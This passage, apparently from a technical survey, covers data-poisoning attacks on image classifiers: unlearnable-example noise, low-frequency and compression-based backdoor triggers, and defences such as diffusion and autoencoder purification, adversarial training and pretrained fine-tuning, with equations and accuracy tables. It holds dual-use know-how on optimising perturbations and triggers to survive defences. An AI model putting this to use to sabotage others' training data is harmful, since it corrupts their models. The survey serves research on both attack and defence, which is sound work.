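Gaussian blur, not shown in the table, hardly helped against any of the seven kinds of noise. It left accuracy on clean data at 94.33%, so it was probably too mild to remove much from the images. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* found that simple compression recovered less accuracy on ImageNet against the random patches and the robust error-minimising noise.

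### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification means processing images before training specifically to remove perturbations. AVATAR does this with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step. The victim first adds some random noise $\epsilon$ to the perturbed image $\tilde x$,

$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

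and then runs the diffusion model's last $t^*$ steps to remove it. The share $\alpha$ depends on $t^*$. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture.

Random noise alone isn't enough to remove the poison. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, where a change of 8 levels is 0.063. With $\alpha=0.9$, this shrinks to 0.06, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. But a class-wise pattern of plus and minus signs, like the one used earlier to explain shortcuts, adds up over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Measured along that pattern, the change is 3.3, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Most of the removal therefore has to happen in the second step, when the diffusion model rebuilds the image from what photographs usually look like and presumably leaves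 out a faint pattern that they don't contain.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem, from which they conclude that protecting images with imperceptible noise is impossible. For an image with $d$ values and a perturbation $\delta$, it requires

$$2\log\!\left(\frac{2\|\delta\|^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\right)\le t^*\beta_{t^*}\le\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

where $\beta_{t^*}$ is the model's noise setting at step $t^*$, $\mu$ is a positive constant and $\Delta$ is an expected squared distance from the clean image. The purified image is then, on average, within a squared distance of $2(\mu+1)\Delta$ of the clean one. This guarantee is empty. The left side can only be smaller than the right if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$, which makes the bound more than 5.6 per pixel value. Two values between −1 and 1 never have a squared difference above 4, so any two images satisfy it. The case for AVATAR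 rests on its experiments.

AVATAR worked well on small images, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 85.69% and 91.57%, though it lowered accuracy on clean data by about four points. On 100 ImageNet classes, where clean training gave 80.05%, it raised accuracy to 72.84% for error-minimising noise and 76.52% for class-targeted error-maximising noise, but only to 59.85% for random patches and 39.79% for robust error-minimising noise. Neural tangent noise had done little harm on these classes, and purification lowered accuracy from 74.74% to 71.08%.

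The victim needs a diffusion model trained on suitable pictures, but these don't have to come from the dataset being cleaned. A model trained on CIFAR-100 cleaned CIFAR-10 better than JPEG or grayscale conversion did. A publicly available model trained on a small version of ImageNet did about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Purification with an autoencoder

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, managed without clean pictures. (This is Yi Yu, not the Yu who led the work on random patches.) A variational autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image $x$ into a compact code and reconstructs it as $\hat x$. They train it on the poisoned images with the loss

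$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\max(\mathrm{KL},\,k)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of codes departs from a standard normal distribution. It limits how much information a code can carry, and the victim sets this limit with $k$. JPEG discards the same kinds of detail from every dataset, whereas the autoencoder learns what to discard. When both degraded the images equally, networks trained on the autoencoder's output were more accurate.

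The theory behind this concerns a feature whose average is $+a$ in one class and $-a$ in the other, with a spread of $\sigma$ within each class. After rescaling, its divergence from a standard normal distribution lies between $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2$ and $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$, where $r=a/\sigma$. The sign pattern had an $r$ of about 7, which gives a divergence of 1.26 to 1.96. For an ordinary feature with $r=1$, it is at most 0.35. If each feature's divergence were limited to 1, the encoder could keep the ordinary feature unchanged but would have to weaken the shortcut, so the limit would most affect the features that make the strongest poison. A real encoder can trade one feature against another, so this is a plausible explanation of the results rather than a proof.

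A tight limit on information also blurs the picture. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second decoder and work in two stages, a method they call D-VAE:

1. Train the autoencoder with a very tight limit, so that most of the perturbation ends up in the difference between the image and its blurry reconstruction.
2. Train the second decoder to predict this difference from the code and a vector learned for each class. It mostly picks up what is regular within a class, which is typical of shortcuts. Subtract its prediction from the image.
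3. Train a new pair of decoders on the result with a looser limit, subtract again, and keep the reconstruction.

The table compares the methods by the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images. The columns for poisoned data show averages over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 and five with stronger noise on CIFAR-10. "Simple compression" is JPEG in the first two columns and the best of three simple operations in the others.

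| Treatment | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned | CIFAR-10, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 15.69 | 77.61 | 9.34 | 15.85 |
| Simple compression | 85.47 | 82.64 | 71.59 | 57.03 | 74.10 |
| AVATAR | 89.61 | 84.67 | 61.09 | 57.00 | 71.59 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 90.01 | 70.72 | 66.20 | 87.63 |

Purifying clean images with D-VAE lowers accuracy by little more than a percentage point on CIFAR-10, but by about seven points on CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many images. D-VAE also works against single-pixel changes. A network trained on images with one altered pixel per class reached 88.95% accuracy after D-VAE treatment, compared with 77.33% after JPEG and 71.62% after AVATAR. The first subtraction is essential here, since accuracy was only 51.71% without that stage.

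On 100 ImageNet classes, D-VAE restored accuracy to an average of 75.00% across four attacks, about 4% below clean training according to Yu and colleagues. Their comparison with simple compression on those images is unreliable because the figures for two of the four attacks match those in their CIFAR-100 table to two decimal places and are probably copying errors.

### Building the operation into the attack

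An attacker who expects a certain kind of processing can include it in the optimisation. If $T$ stands for a random operation, the attacker replaces the loss on $x+\Delta$ with its average over many draws of $T$, for example

$$\min_\Delta\;\mathbb{E}_T\Big[L\big(F(T(x+\Delta),\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Handling random crops and flips in this way restored gradient matching almost completely. Compression is an obstacle because of its rounding step. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction.

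Differentiable JPEG replaces rounding with a smooth approximation. A common choice for a number $u$ with nearest whole number $[u]$ is $[u]+(u-[u])^3$. In the earlier example, 0.46 becomes 0.097 instead of 0, with a slope of 0.63. The optimiser can use this slope to make a slightly larger change to the coefficient. At 0.5, real rounding gives 1 and the change survives.

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, noise optimised through grayscale conversion withstood grayscale conversion, but noise optimised through JPEG at a quality of 10 still failed. This is partly because a perturbation within a bound of 8 can change the finest brightness coefficient by at most about 53, even if it is devoted entirely to that coefficient. That is enough to survive a quantisation step of 50, but the step at a quality of 10 is 255, so the attacker would have to rely on broader waves. The paper also suggests averaging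 over many JPEG qualities but doesn't test it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, had more success with milder compression. They compute one perturbation for each class, so that the owner of the images can send the perturbations to authorised users, who subtract them. A surrogate ResNet-18 learns from the altered images, while the perturbations change to minimise the average of

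$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the surrogate gives to class $j$. Wang and colleagues derive this from mutual information, with the aim of making the network's output independent of the image. But the formula only measures how unsure the network is about each image separately. Suppose it gives one image probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another 0.01 and 0.99. The formula yields a low value of 0.056 for both, although the output depends almost entirely on the image. In practice the objective is probably close to that of error-minimising noise, since a surrogate trained on the correct labels usually becomes confident in them.

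The following accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, in per cent, are averages over five convolutional networks. All the noise has a bound of 4.

| Noise | No compression | JPEG, quality 75 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | 17.62 | 52.91 | 35.3 |
| Error-minimising | 17.82 | 49.34 | 31.5 |
| Class-targeted error-maximising | 25.92 | 67.87 | 42.0 |
| Reversible, without differentiable JPEG | 11.45 | 63.53 | 52.1 |
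| Reversible, with differentiable JPEG | 11.80 | 39.12 | 27.3 |

Wang and colleagues write that compression improved accuracy by 38% on average before they added differentiable JPEG. This must mean percentage points, and the first four rows average about 40. The recovery is unsurprising because the same compression changed pixel values in clean images by 5.97 levels on average, more than the noise was allowed to change any single value.

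Using differentiable JPEG in the optimisation lowered the victim's accuracy after compression from 63.53% to 39.12%, an improvement for the poisoner. Accuracy was slightly higher (41.51%) under milder compression at a quality of 85, perhaps because the optimisation had used a quality of 75. Wang and colleagues see "no significant variation" between these settings and no compression, but in their figures compression still more than tripled accuracy, from 11.80% to 39.12%.

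### Patterns in low frequencies

Another response is to keep the perturbation out of the frequencies that compression discards, which means using a broad pattern instead of a fine one. The derivation of the checkerboard implies that a broad trigger stands out less from the photograph than a fine one of the same strength, so the network may need a stronger trigger or more examples to learn it.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found strong traces of high frequencies in the triggers that researchers had used until then. Even a plain white square has them, because of its sharp edges. To make a smooth trigger $r$, they start from a blank pattern and a trained network, and go through images that do not yet receive the attacker's label $t$. For each one they compute

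$$\delta=-\nabla_x L\big(F(x,\theta),\,t\big),\qquad r\leftarrow r+g*\delta$$

where $g*\delta$ means that a low-pass filter $g$ has removed the fine detail from the gradient. They repeat this until the trigger fools the network often enough. Filtering at every step matters. If the attacker optimises first and only checks smoothness afterwards, sharp spikes appear that break the constraint.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and relabelled, a small convolutional network gave the attacker's label to 97.25% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.54%, about one point below normal. Triggers made by just blurring random patches or photographs succeeded 75.54% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy to 76.29%. Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid detectors that look for unusual frequencies. A smooth trigger like this should also survive JPEG better than a fine one, but their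 main experiments did not test compression, so the 97.25% is not evidence that it does.

Hiding a trigger in an image's frequencies isn't enough for it to survive compression. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) changes selected frequencies across the whole image by amounts too small to see. But *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier invisible triggers fail after compression, including the one used by FTrojan, another attack that hides its trigger in chosen frequencies.

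The same paper uses compression as the trigger. The attacker compresses the poisoned images using a map that assigns different quality to different regions, while clean images have uniform quality. The network learns the resulting pattern of compression damage. This trigger withstands a second round of JPEG better than the older ones, but how well depends on the quality of that second round and on the map. The attacker also needs to control how the poisoned images are first compressed, and may lose that control if a website recompresses uploads.

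### Operations the attacker did not plan for

The victim can choose how to process the data after the attacker has published it. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that nobody can protect a published photograph against every future countermeasure.

Poisoning noise often survives a single operation it was not designed to withstand. For example, grayscale conversion hardly affected class-targeted error-maximising noise, and autoregressive noise kept most of its effect, but both failed against JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues tested their noise on EasyDL, a commercial service whose network and training procedure they did not know, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.20% to 16.33%. This is good evidence that noise can survive an ordinary unknown system, but it does not show that noise can survive one whose operator is trying to remove it.

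Coarse patterns survive preprocessing best. Although the random patches were designed to survive cropping rather than compression, they kept more of their effect under JPEG than any other noise in Dolatabadi and colleagues' comparison. With the noise at four times the usual strength, a network reached only 41.41% accuracy after simple compression and 41.70% after AVATAR. But noise this strong is easy to see, since it changes each pixel value by about 18 levels on average. D-VAE also restored accuracy to 86.43% despite the stronger noise.

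Robust error-minimising noise is a better example because it stays within the usual bound. It was designed to withstand adversarial training, but it also kept much of its effect after AVATAR on the 100 ImageNet classes. Yu and colleagues used D-VAE to recover 72.56% accuracy from data poisoned with the same kind of noise.

Two methods from 2026 come with stronger claims. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) computes its noise using only linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, this noise and the random patches were the most robust of the methods compared at JPEG qualities from 90 down to 10. The paper suggests that they are robust because they are linearly separable. For the patches, coarseness may matter as much, since a pixel-by-pixel random pattern is just as separable but fails after a simple crop.

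*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads its noise over low and high frequencies, so the low-frequency noise remains when the high frequencies are lost. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed close to random guessing across a wide range of JPEG qualities, even with a low-pass filter added. This is the best reported result against compression, but the method was designed to withstand the loss of high frequencies. A purifier such as D-VAE, which learns the noise from the poisoned images and subtracts it, would be a harder test.

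## Surviving changes in how the victim trains

A victim can change the training instead of the altered images. In most of the tests so far, the victim trained a new network in the ordinary way, on labelled images that all carried the noise. Most people who collect images from the web can instead train against worst-case changes to the images, learn without labels, start from a network that already recognises objects, or add clean images from elsewhere.

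### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the victim adds fresh error-maximising noise to the images at every step:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{r_i}\;L\big(F(x_i+r_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

No entry of the victim's change $r_i$ may be larger than a radius $\rho$. People normally use this method to defend networks against evasion attacks, but *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts it to defend against poisoning.

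Adversarial training works against unlearnable examples partly because the victim's perturbations can cancel a small shortcut. In the earlier two-class example, the poisoner adds or subtracts a pattern of signs with a strength of 8 levels, which shifts each class by 1.74 along that pattern. With a radius of 8, the victim can remove the whole pattern. With a radius of 4, a shift of 0.87 remains, which is still about three and a half times the natural variation.

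But error-minimising noise with a bound of 8 does almost nothing at a radius of 4, so cancellation is only part of the explanation. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu et al.) compared the training loss on clean and altered images. As the radius grew, the two curves came together, because the victim's changes raised the loss again.

Their robust error-minimising noise therefore includes the victim's changes in the optimisation:

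$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\Delta_i}\;\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{r_i}\;L\big(F(T(x_i+\Delta_i)+r_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

$T$ denotes the random data augmentations. To adjust the noise $\Delta_i$, the poisoner samples several augmentations and, for each one, takes a few gradient steps to search for the $r_i$ that raises the loss most. The poisoner then holds these $r_i$ fixed and updates $\Delta_i$ to lower the average loss. The surrogate trains on a batch perturbed in the same way, and the process repeats.

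The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for each radius the victim might choose. All the noise has a bound of 8, and the poisoner made the robust noise for a radius of 4.

| Victim's radius | Clean data | Error-minimising | Class-targeted error-maximising | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 16.27 | 27.09 |
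| 1 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 41.53 | 28.21 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 85.13 | 30.69 |
| 3 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 89.41 | 35.80 |
| 4 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 88.96 | 48.16 |

Class-targeted error-maximising noise fails even against adversarial training with a radius of 1, which is far too small to cancel the noise. The noise consists of features that predict a class well but can be destroyed by tiny changes, and adversarial training trains a network to ignore such features. The robust noise keeps some effect at every radius, but it harms a victim who trains normally less than ordinary error-minimising noise does.

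Adversarial training also lowers the victim's accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of a network trained on clean data fell from 80.66% without adversarial training to 66.62% with it at a radius of 4. The robust noise lowered this further, to 41.66%.

The augmentation step in the formula was essential. Robust noise made without it still held the victim's accuracy to 18.55% under ordinary training, but under adversarial training with a radius of 4, accuracy reached 89.41%, as if the data were clean. The victims cropped and flipped their images in both tests, so this noise withstood augmentation alone but not augmentation combined with adversarial training.

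Transfer between architectures was uneven. With a radius of 4 and noise generated using a ResNet-18, accuracy was 40.65% on ResNet-50 and 65.23% on VGG-16, but 81.48% on DenseNet-121, which reached only 83.27% on clean data. Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 is poorly suited to adversarial training. That would explain its low accuracy on clean data, but not why the noise reduced its accuracy by only 1.79 percentage points. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) later proposed a more stable version of the noise and compared it with the original under adversarial training.

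### Making the classes overlap

Robust error-minimising noise has a built-in limit. If the victim's radius $\rho$ is at least as large as the poisoner's bound $\varepsilon$, then for any network and any noise

$$\max_{r}\;L\big(F(x+\Delta+r,\theta),\,y\big)\;\ge\;L\big(F(x,\theta),\,y\big)$$

because the victim can choose $r=-\Delta$ and restore the original image. The noise therefore can't push the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the poisoner's bound must exceed the victim's radius. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes this as the consensus of the field at the time: poison within the victim's radius can hardly harm adversarial training.

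In 2023, Wen and co-authors challenged the consensus with entangled features, a poisoning method that makes images of different classes share features. The "push" version moves each image's feature vector away from the average of its own class, and the "pull" version moves it towards the average of the nearest other class. Neither version is designed to produce a low loss, so the inequality doesn't rule them out.

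The victim's changes also help less here, because the victim chooses $r$ to raise the loss, not to remove the noise. With error-minimising noise, these two goals largely coincide, since removing the noise raises the loss. But if the noise already makes a cat look more like a dog to the network, the change that raises the loss most will probably make it look even more like a dog.

Pulling an image towards another class resembles the class-targeted noise of Fowl and colleagues, which failed at a radius of 1, so moving images towards the wrong class is not enough. The shared features presumably must also be ones a network still relies on after adversarial training.

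### Training without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to match augmented copies of an image and tell different images apart. The victim then usually freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its features. Noise that predicts the label doesn't help the network in the first stage, which uses no labels. The augmentation is also stronger than in ordinary training. It shifts colours and turns some copies grey, and grayscale conversion alone removes most of the effect of error-minimising noise.

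*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) tested existing noise against SimCLR, a common contrastive method, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training on clean data gave 91.3% accuracy.

| Noise on the training images | Accuracy after SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|
| Random patches | 90.6 |
| Error-minimising | 89.0 |
| Autoregressive | 88.8 |
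| Robust error-minimising | 88.6 |
| Entangled features | 87.5 |
| Neural tangent | 86.9 |
| One pixel per class | 86.7 |
| Class-targeted error-maximising | 48.4 |
| Untargeted error-maximising | 41.5 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 38.7 |

Most of these methods had reduced accuracy under ordinary training to close to random guessing, but here they lowered the victim's accuracy by less than five points. Noise designed for adversarial training was no more effective than the rest.

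*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) introduced contrastive poisoning. As with error-minimising noise, the poisoner alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise, but both steps lower the contrastive loss rather than a classification loss. The noise makes the two copies of an image easy to match, so the network can achieve a low loss without learning what the image shows.

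The poisoner makes the noise stronger by computing gradients through the augmentation, so that the noise still works after cropping and colour changes. MoCo and BYOL compare one copy's features with those from a second network, whose parameters are a moving average of the first's. Ordinary training ignores the gradient through the second network, but the poisoner uses the gradients through both networks, which also strengthens the noise.

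With a separate perturbation for each image, contrastive poisoning lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 44.9%, and MoCo's from 91.8% to 55.1%. BYOL was the most resistant, and the most effective attack lowered its accuracy from 92.2% to 56.9%. He and colleagues suggest that the second network adds a constraint, because the noise has to make the copies match through both networks. Noise made with SimCLR didn't transfer well to the other two methods, so a poisoner who doesn't know which method the victim uses should make the noise with one that has a moving average.

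The damage carries over to other tasks. When a network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 was frozen and used to classify clean images from STL-10, another photograph collection, its accuracy was 43.1% instead of 78.2%. The noise was less effective on 100 ImageNet classes, where SimCLR's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2%. He and colleagues also report that adversarial training doesn't help the victim, and that an augmentation based on matrix completion, which fills in missing values, works better.

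The two papers report different results for error-maximising noise. He and colleagues found contrastive learning mostly unaffected by it, but Wang, Zhu and Gao measured accuracies of 41.5% and 48.4%. The results probably differ because He and colleagues trained the final linear classifier on clean images, while Wang, Zhu and Gao trained it on altered ones. If so, the contrastive network had still learned useful features, and a victim with some clean labelled images could recover most of the accuracy.

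Wang, Zhu and Gao say that contrastive poisoning is ineffective against ordinary supervised training, while He and colleagues say that it does harm it. The two claims may concern different versions of the attack, because He and colleagues also made one with a single perturbation per class, which would give a supervised network an obvious shortcut.

A victim can try both supervised and contrastive training and keep the better network, so Wang, Zhu and Gao judge noise by the higher of the two accuracies. To keep both low, they compute the noise with the ordinary error-minimising or error-maximising objective but apply contrastive learning's stronger augmentation. This works because training a supervised network with that augmentation also indirectly lowers the contrastive loss.

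With this change, error-minimising noise left SimCLR with 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 89.0%. The class-targeted error-maximising version left it with 39.1% instead of 48.4%. Both took at most a third as long as three methods that optimise the contrastive loss itself. On 100 ImageNet classes, Wang, Zhu and Gao report 7.5% accuracy for the error-minimising version.

One possible explanation for why only some noise works is how much it changes two properties of the features: how close together the network places two copies of the same image, and how evenly it spreads out different images. Across 16 kinds of noise, larger changes went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. But ten kinds left accuracy above 86% and the other six brought it below 49%, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between these two groups.

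### Starting from a pretrained network

Unlearnable examples work because a new network learns the noise sooner than it learns the objects. A network pretrained on ImageNet already recognises many objects, so the noise loses this lead. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of such networks on altered images. A ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 data, 61.82% with error-minimising noise and 74.46% with robust error-minimising noise.

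They then replaced the pretrained layers one at a time with random ones, and accuracy gradually fell. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. With error-minimising noise, the parameters of a new network moved only a little. Those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did with clean data, and accuracy on clean test images rose along with training accuracy.

Their own method is called BAIT, for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". Let $x$ be an image of class $i$, and let every class $j$ have its own perturbation $\delta_j$. The poisoner solves

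$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(F(x+\delta_j,\theta),\,j\big)\Big],\;\; j\neq i,\qquad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(F(x+\delta_i,\theta),\,i\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the image is a cat. In the right-hand part, the surrogate learns to classify the cat with "cat" noise as a cat. In the left-hand part, the poisoner adds "ship" noise to the cat and adjusts that noise until the surrogate classifies the image as a ship. The wrong labels are used only in this calculation. In the published data, cat images have "cat" noise and the label "cat", so checking the labels does not reveal the poisoning.

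The switch matters because a pretrained surrogate soon classifies a cat correctly with or without noise. The loss is then close to zero, so its gradient barely strengthens the noise. When a cat picture has the target label "ship", the noise has to outweigh the cat. Noise that can do this on a pretrained network probably consists largely of features that the network already responds to, much like the trigger in *Narcissus*.

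The algorithm looks one training step ahead, like a shorter version of *MetaPoison*:

1. Copy the surrogate, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, and train the copy for one step on images with their own class's noise and correct labels.
2. Add another class's noise to the images, and adjust the noise to make the copy give that other class as its answer.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on images with the updated noise and correct labels, and start again.

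A generator network produces the noise, and the poisoner averages its output over the images in each class to get one perturbation per class. The poisoner uses harder wrong classes in each of three stages: first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. The first stage alone reduced the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.68%, the first two to 20.60%, and all three to 14.40%.

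The table shows the percentage accuracy of four ImageNet-pretrained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five runs with a bound of 8.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.10 | 86.48 | 88.39 | 87.17 |
| Error-minimising | 61.82 | 57.54 | 80.90 | 63.31 |
| Robust error-minimising | 74.46 | 85.06 | 63.32 | 61.05 |
| Ren and colleagues' noise | 82.72 | 85.68 | 87.67 | 86.30 |
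| Random patches | 54.20 | 65.00 | 55.63 | 62.66 |
| Game-theoretic generator | 23.17 | 71.42 | 45.77 | 72.31 |
| BAIT | 14.40 | 14.82 | 22.14 | 20.32 |

A pretrained surrogate doesn't fully explain BAIT's advantage. When Li and colleagues gave the older methods one too, error-minimising noise still left the ResNet-18 with 59.84% accuracy, and robust error-minimising noise left it with 56.08%. BAIT was also almost as effective on CIFAR-100 with a randomly initialised surrogate, leaving 22.83% accuracy compared with 20.77% for the pretrained surrogate and 55.73% for clean data. The pretrained network still learned something from BAIT's images, since guessing among 100 classes would give 1%.

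In the table above, the poisoner optimised and tested the noise on the same architecture, so the table doesn't measure transfer, but other tests do. Noise made with the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 left a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 with 20.58% accuracy and one pretrained on SVHN's house numbers with 9.75%. Noise optimised on CIFAR-10 also worked on larger images. Accuracy was 24.91% on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, compared with 43.91% for the best older method, and 24.22% on 100 ImageNet classes that the victim's pretraining had not included. Li and colleagues give no clean accuracies for those two tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

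They also report that their method leaves three pretrained transformers, including ViT-B/16, with lower accuracy than the older methods do. In general, the transformers resisted unlearnable noise more strongly. For example, a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with Ren and colleagues' noise still had accuracy above 90%. Backdoors can also work when the victim starts from a pretrained network, as the checkerboard did when victims fine-tuned ImageNet networks.

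BAIT withstands JPEG compression down to a quality of 20, where the victim's accuracy was 27.48%. At a quality of 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% from clean images compressed the same way. Blanking out squares or mixing images together during training barely raised accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test adversarial training, or methods such as D-VAE that learn the noise and subtract it. These could seriously weaken BAIT, because noise that is identical for every image of a class is comparatively easy to estimate.

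Their victim was also fairly weak. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 usually reaches about 94.5% accuracy, ten points more than their fine-tuned network reached on clean data. The small images may explain the gap, as with the ordinary ResNet-18 in Alberti and colleagues' tests. A victim with a better fine-tuning procedure might also resist the noise better.

Li and colleagues identify transfer to other tasks as the main open problem. They took noise made for classification and added it to images for segmentation, in which a network outlines each object. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. A method designed for segmentation did better in all five categories they list.

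### Freezing the early layers

A victim can also freeze some of the pretrained layers. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) found that freezing the early layers weakens the poison most. With the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks frozen, clean CIFAR-10 data gave 90.54% accuracy, error-minimising noise 64.93%, and robust error-minimising noise 45.76%. The difference between freezing early and late blocks was greatest for autoregressive noise, which gave 79.27% accuracy with the first two frozen and 12.41% with the last two frozen. This is probably because a network has to learn new filters to detect that noise, and frozen early layers can't change theirs.

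Their explanation is that pretrained early layers respond to the broad structures of photographs, while most unlearnable noise lies in middle and high frequencies. They measured how much of the noise gets through with the ratio

$$\frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the output of a given layer. The ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on the noise, but stayed low in pretrained ones with frozen early layers. There, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine above 0.98 in the first two blocks.

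A cosine of 0.98 still allows a perpendicular change about a fifth as large as the features themselves, which later layers could use as a shortcut. The accuracies also remain well below the 90.54% for clean data, so the frozen layers weaken the noise without removing it.

Computing the noise on the same pretrained weights as the victim's was only a partial solution. It held accuracy to 28% when the weights matched exactly, but left 45% or more when the victim started from other weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues therefore propose Shallow Semantic Camouflage. While the surrogate trains on altered images, an extra penalty keeps its early layers close to those of a fixed reference network:

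$$\lambda\,\big\|G\big(\phi_s(x+\delta)\big)-G\big(\phi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

$G$ is the Gram matrix, which measures how strongly the channels of a layer respond together. If one channel gives $(1,2)$ at two positions and another gives $(2,0)$, their joint entry is $1\cdot2+2\cdot0=2$. The matrix captures texture but not its location in the image. In the published algorithm, the penalty changes the surrogate's weights and affects the noise only indirectly. It probably makes the surrogate's early layers filter the noise much as the victim's would, so the poisoner ends up with noise that passes through the victim's early layers.

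When the victim model was an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers, this noise held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% for the best of seven older methods. Noise made with a ResNet-18 surrogate held accuracy to 35.44% on ResNet-50, 27.95% on DenseNet-121 and 42.17% on VGG-11.

Wang, Ni and colleagues then tried a stricter form of pretraining, in which extra classifiers force the early layers to distinguish the classes on their own. Accuracy rose to 47.17%, and to 55.29% with the strictest setting. They tested no transformers and did not compare their noise with BAIT. The published results can't show which method is stronger, because the victims differ in which layers they train and in their accuracy on clean data.

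### Adding clean images

When a poisoner alters only some of the images, a victim who trains from scratch usually learns almost nothing useful from those images, but the model is not damaged, because it is no less accurate than one trained on the clean images alone.

Li and colleagues made the same comparison with the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second column shows accuracy after training on only the clean data, and the other columns show accuracy after training on all the data.

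| Share of images altered | Clean part alone | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.13 | 83.58 | 84.18 | 83.06 |
| 50% | 80.02 | 83.04 | 82.69 | 81.11 |
| 80% | 73.88 | 80.52 | 81.09 | 74.95 |
| 90% | 67.57 | 77.28 | 79.81 | 71.88 |
| 100% | – | 61.82 | 74.46 | 14.40 |

BAIT's images are almost useless to this victim but do no noticeable damage. Li and colleagues point out that including them lowers accuracy slightly when 10% to 30% of the data carries the noise, but the largest drop is about half a percentage point. When 90% carries it, including the altered images raises accuracy by more than four points. Leaving a tenth of the data clean is enough to raise the network's accuracy from 14.40% to 71.88%.

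This happens because the network can't fit clean images by responding to noise that they don't contain. It has to learn the objects, and can then recognise them in the altered images. Autoregressive noise and the noise based on Bayes error still did damage in such mixtures, but those victims trained from scratch.

Adversarial training helps the network learn from the altered images. Fu and colleagues added robust error-minimising noise to 80% of CIFAR-10. With an adversarial training radius of 2, training on the full dataset gave 82.98% accuracy, while training on only the clean 20% gave 83.37%, so adding the altered images didn't help. With a radius of 4, the full dataset gave 88.09% and the clean 20% gave 79.41%. The altered images had become almost as useful as clean ones, even though training on altered images alone gave only 48.16%.

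Making images useless for training is enough for someone who only wants privacy, but they have to alter all of their photographs. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that leaving a single photograph of a person unaltered made the protection much weaker.

### Later training methods

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly argue that the trainer has an advantage because it acts second. A user alters a photograph once and publishes it, and nobody can update the copies that others have already collected. The trainer can later choose any method, including one invented after the photograph appeared, so the perturbation has to withstand every future method. Better noise for new photographs doesn't help, because a face changes slowly and the trainer can ignore the new pictures and keep using the old ones.

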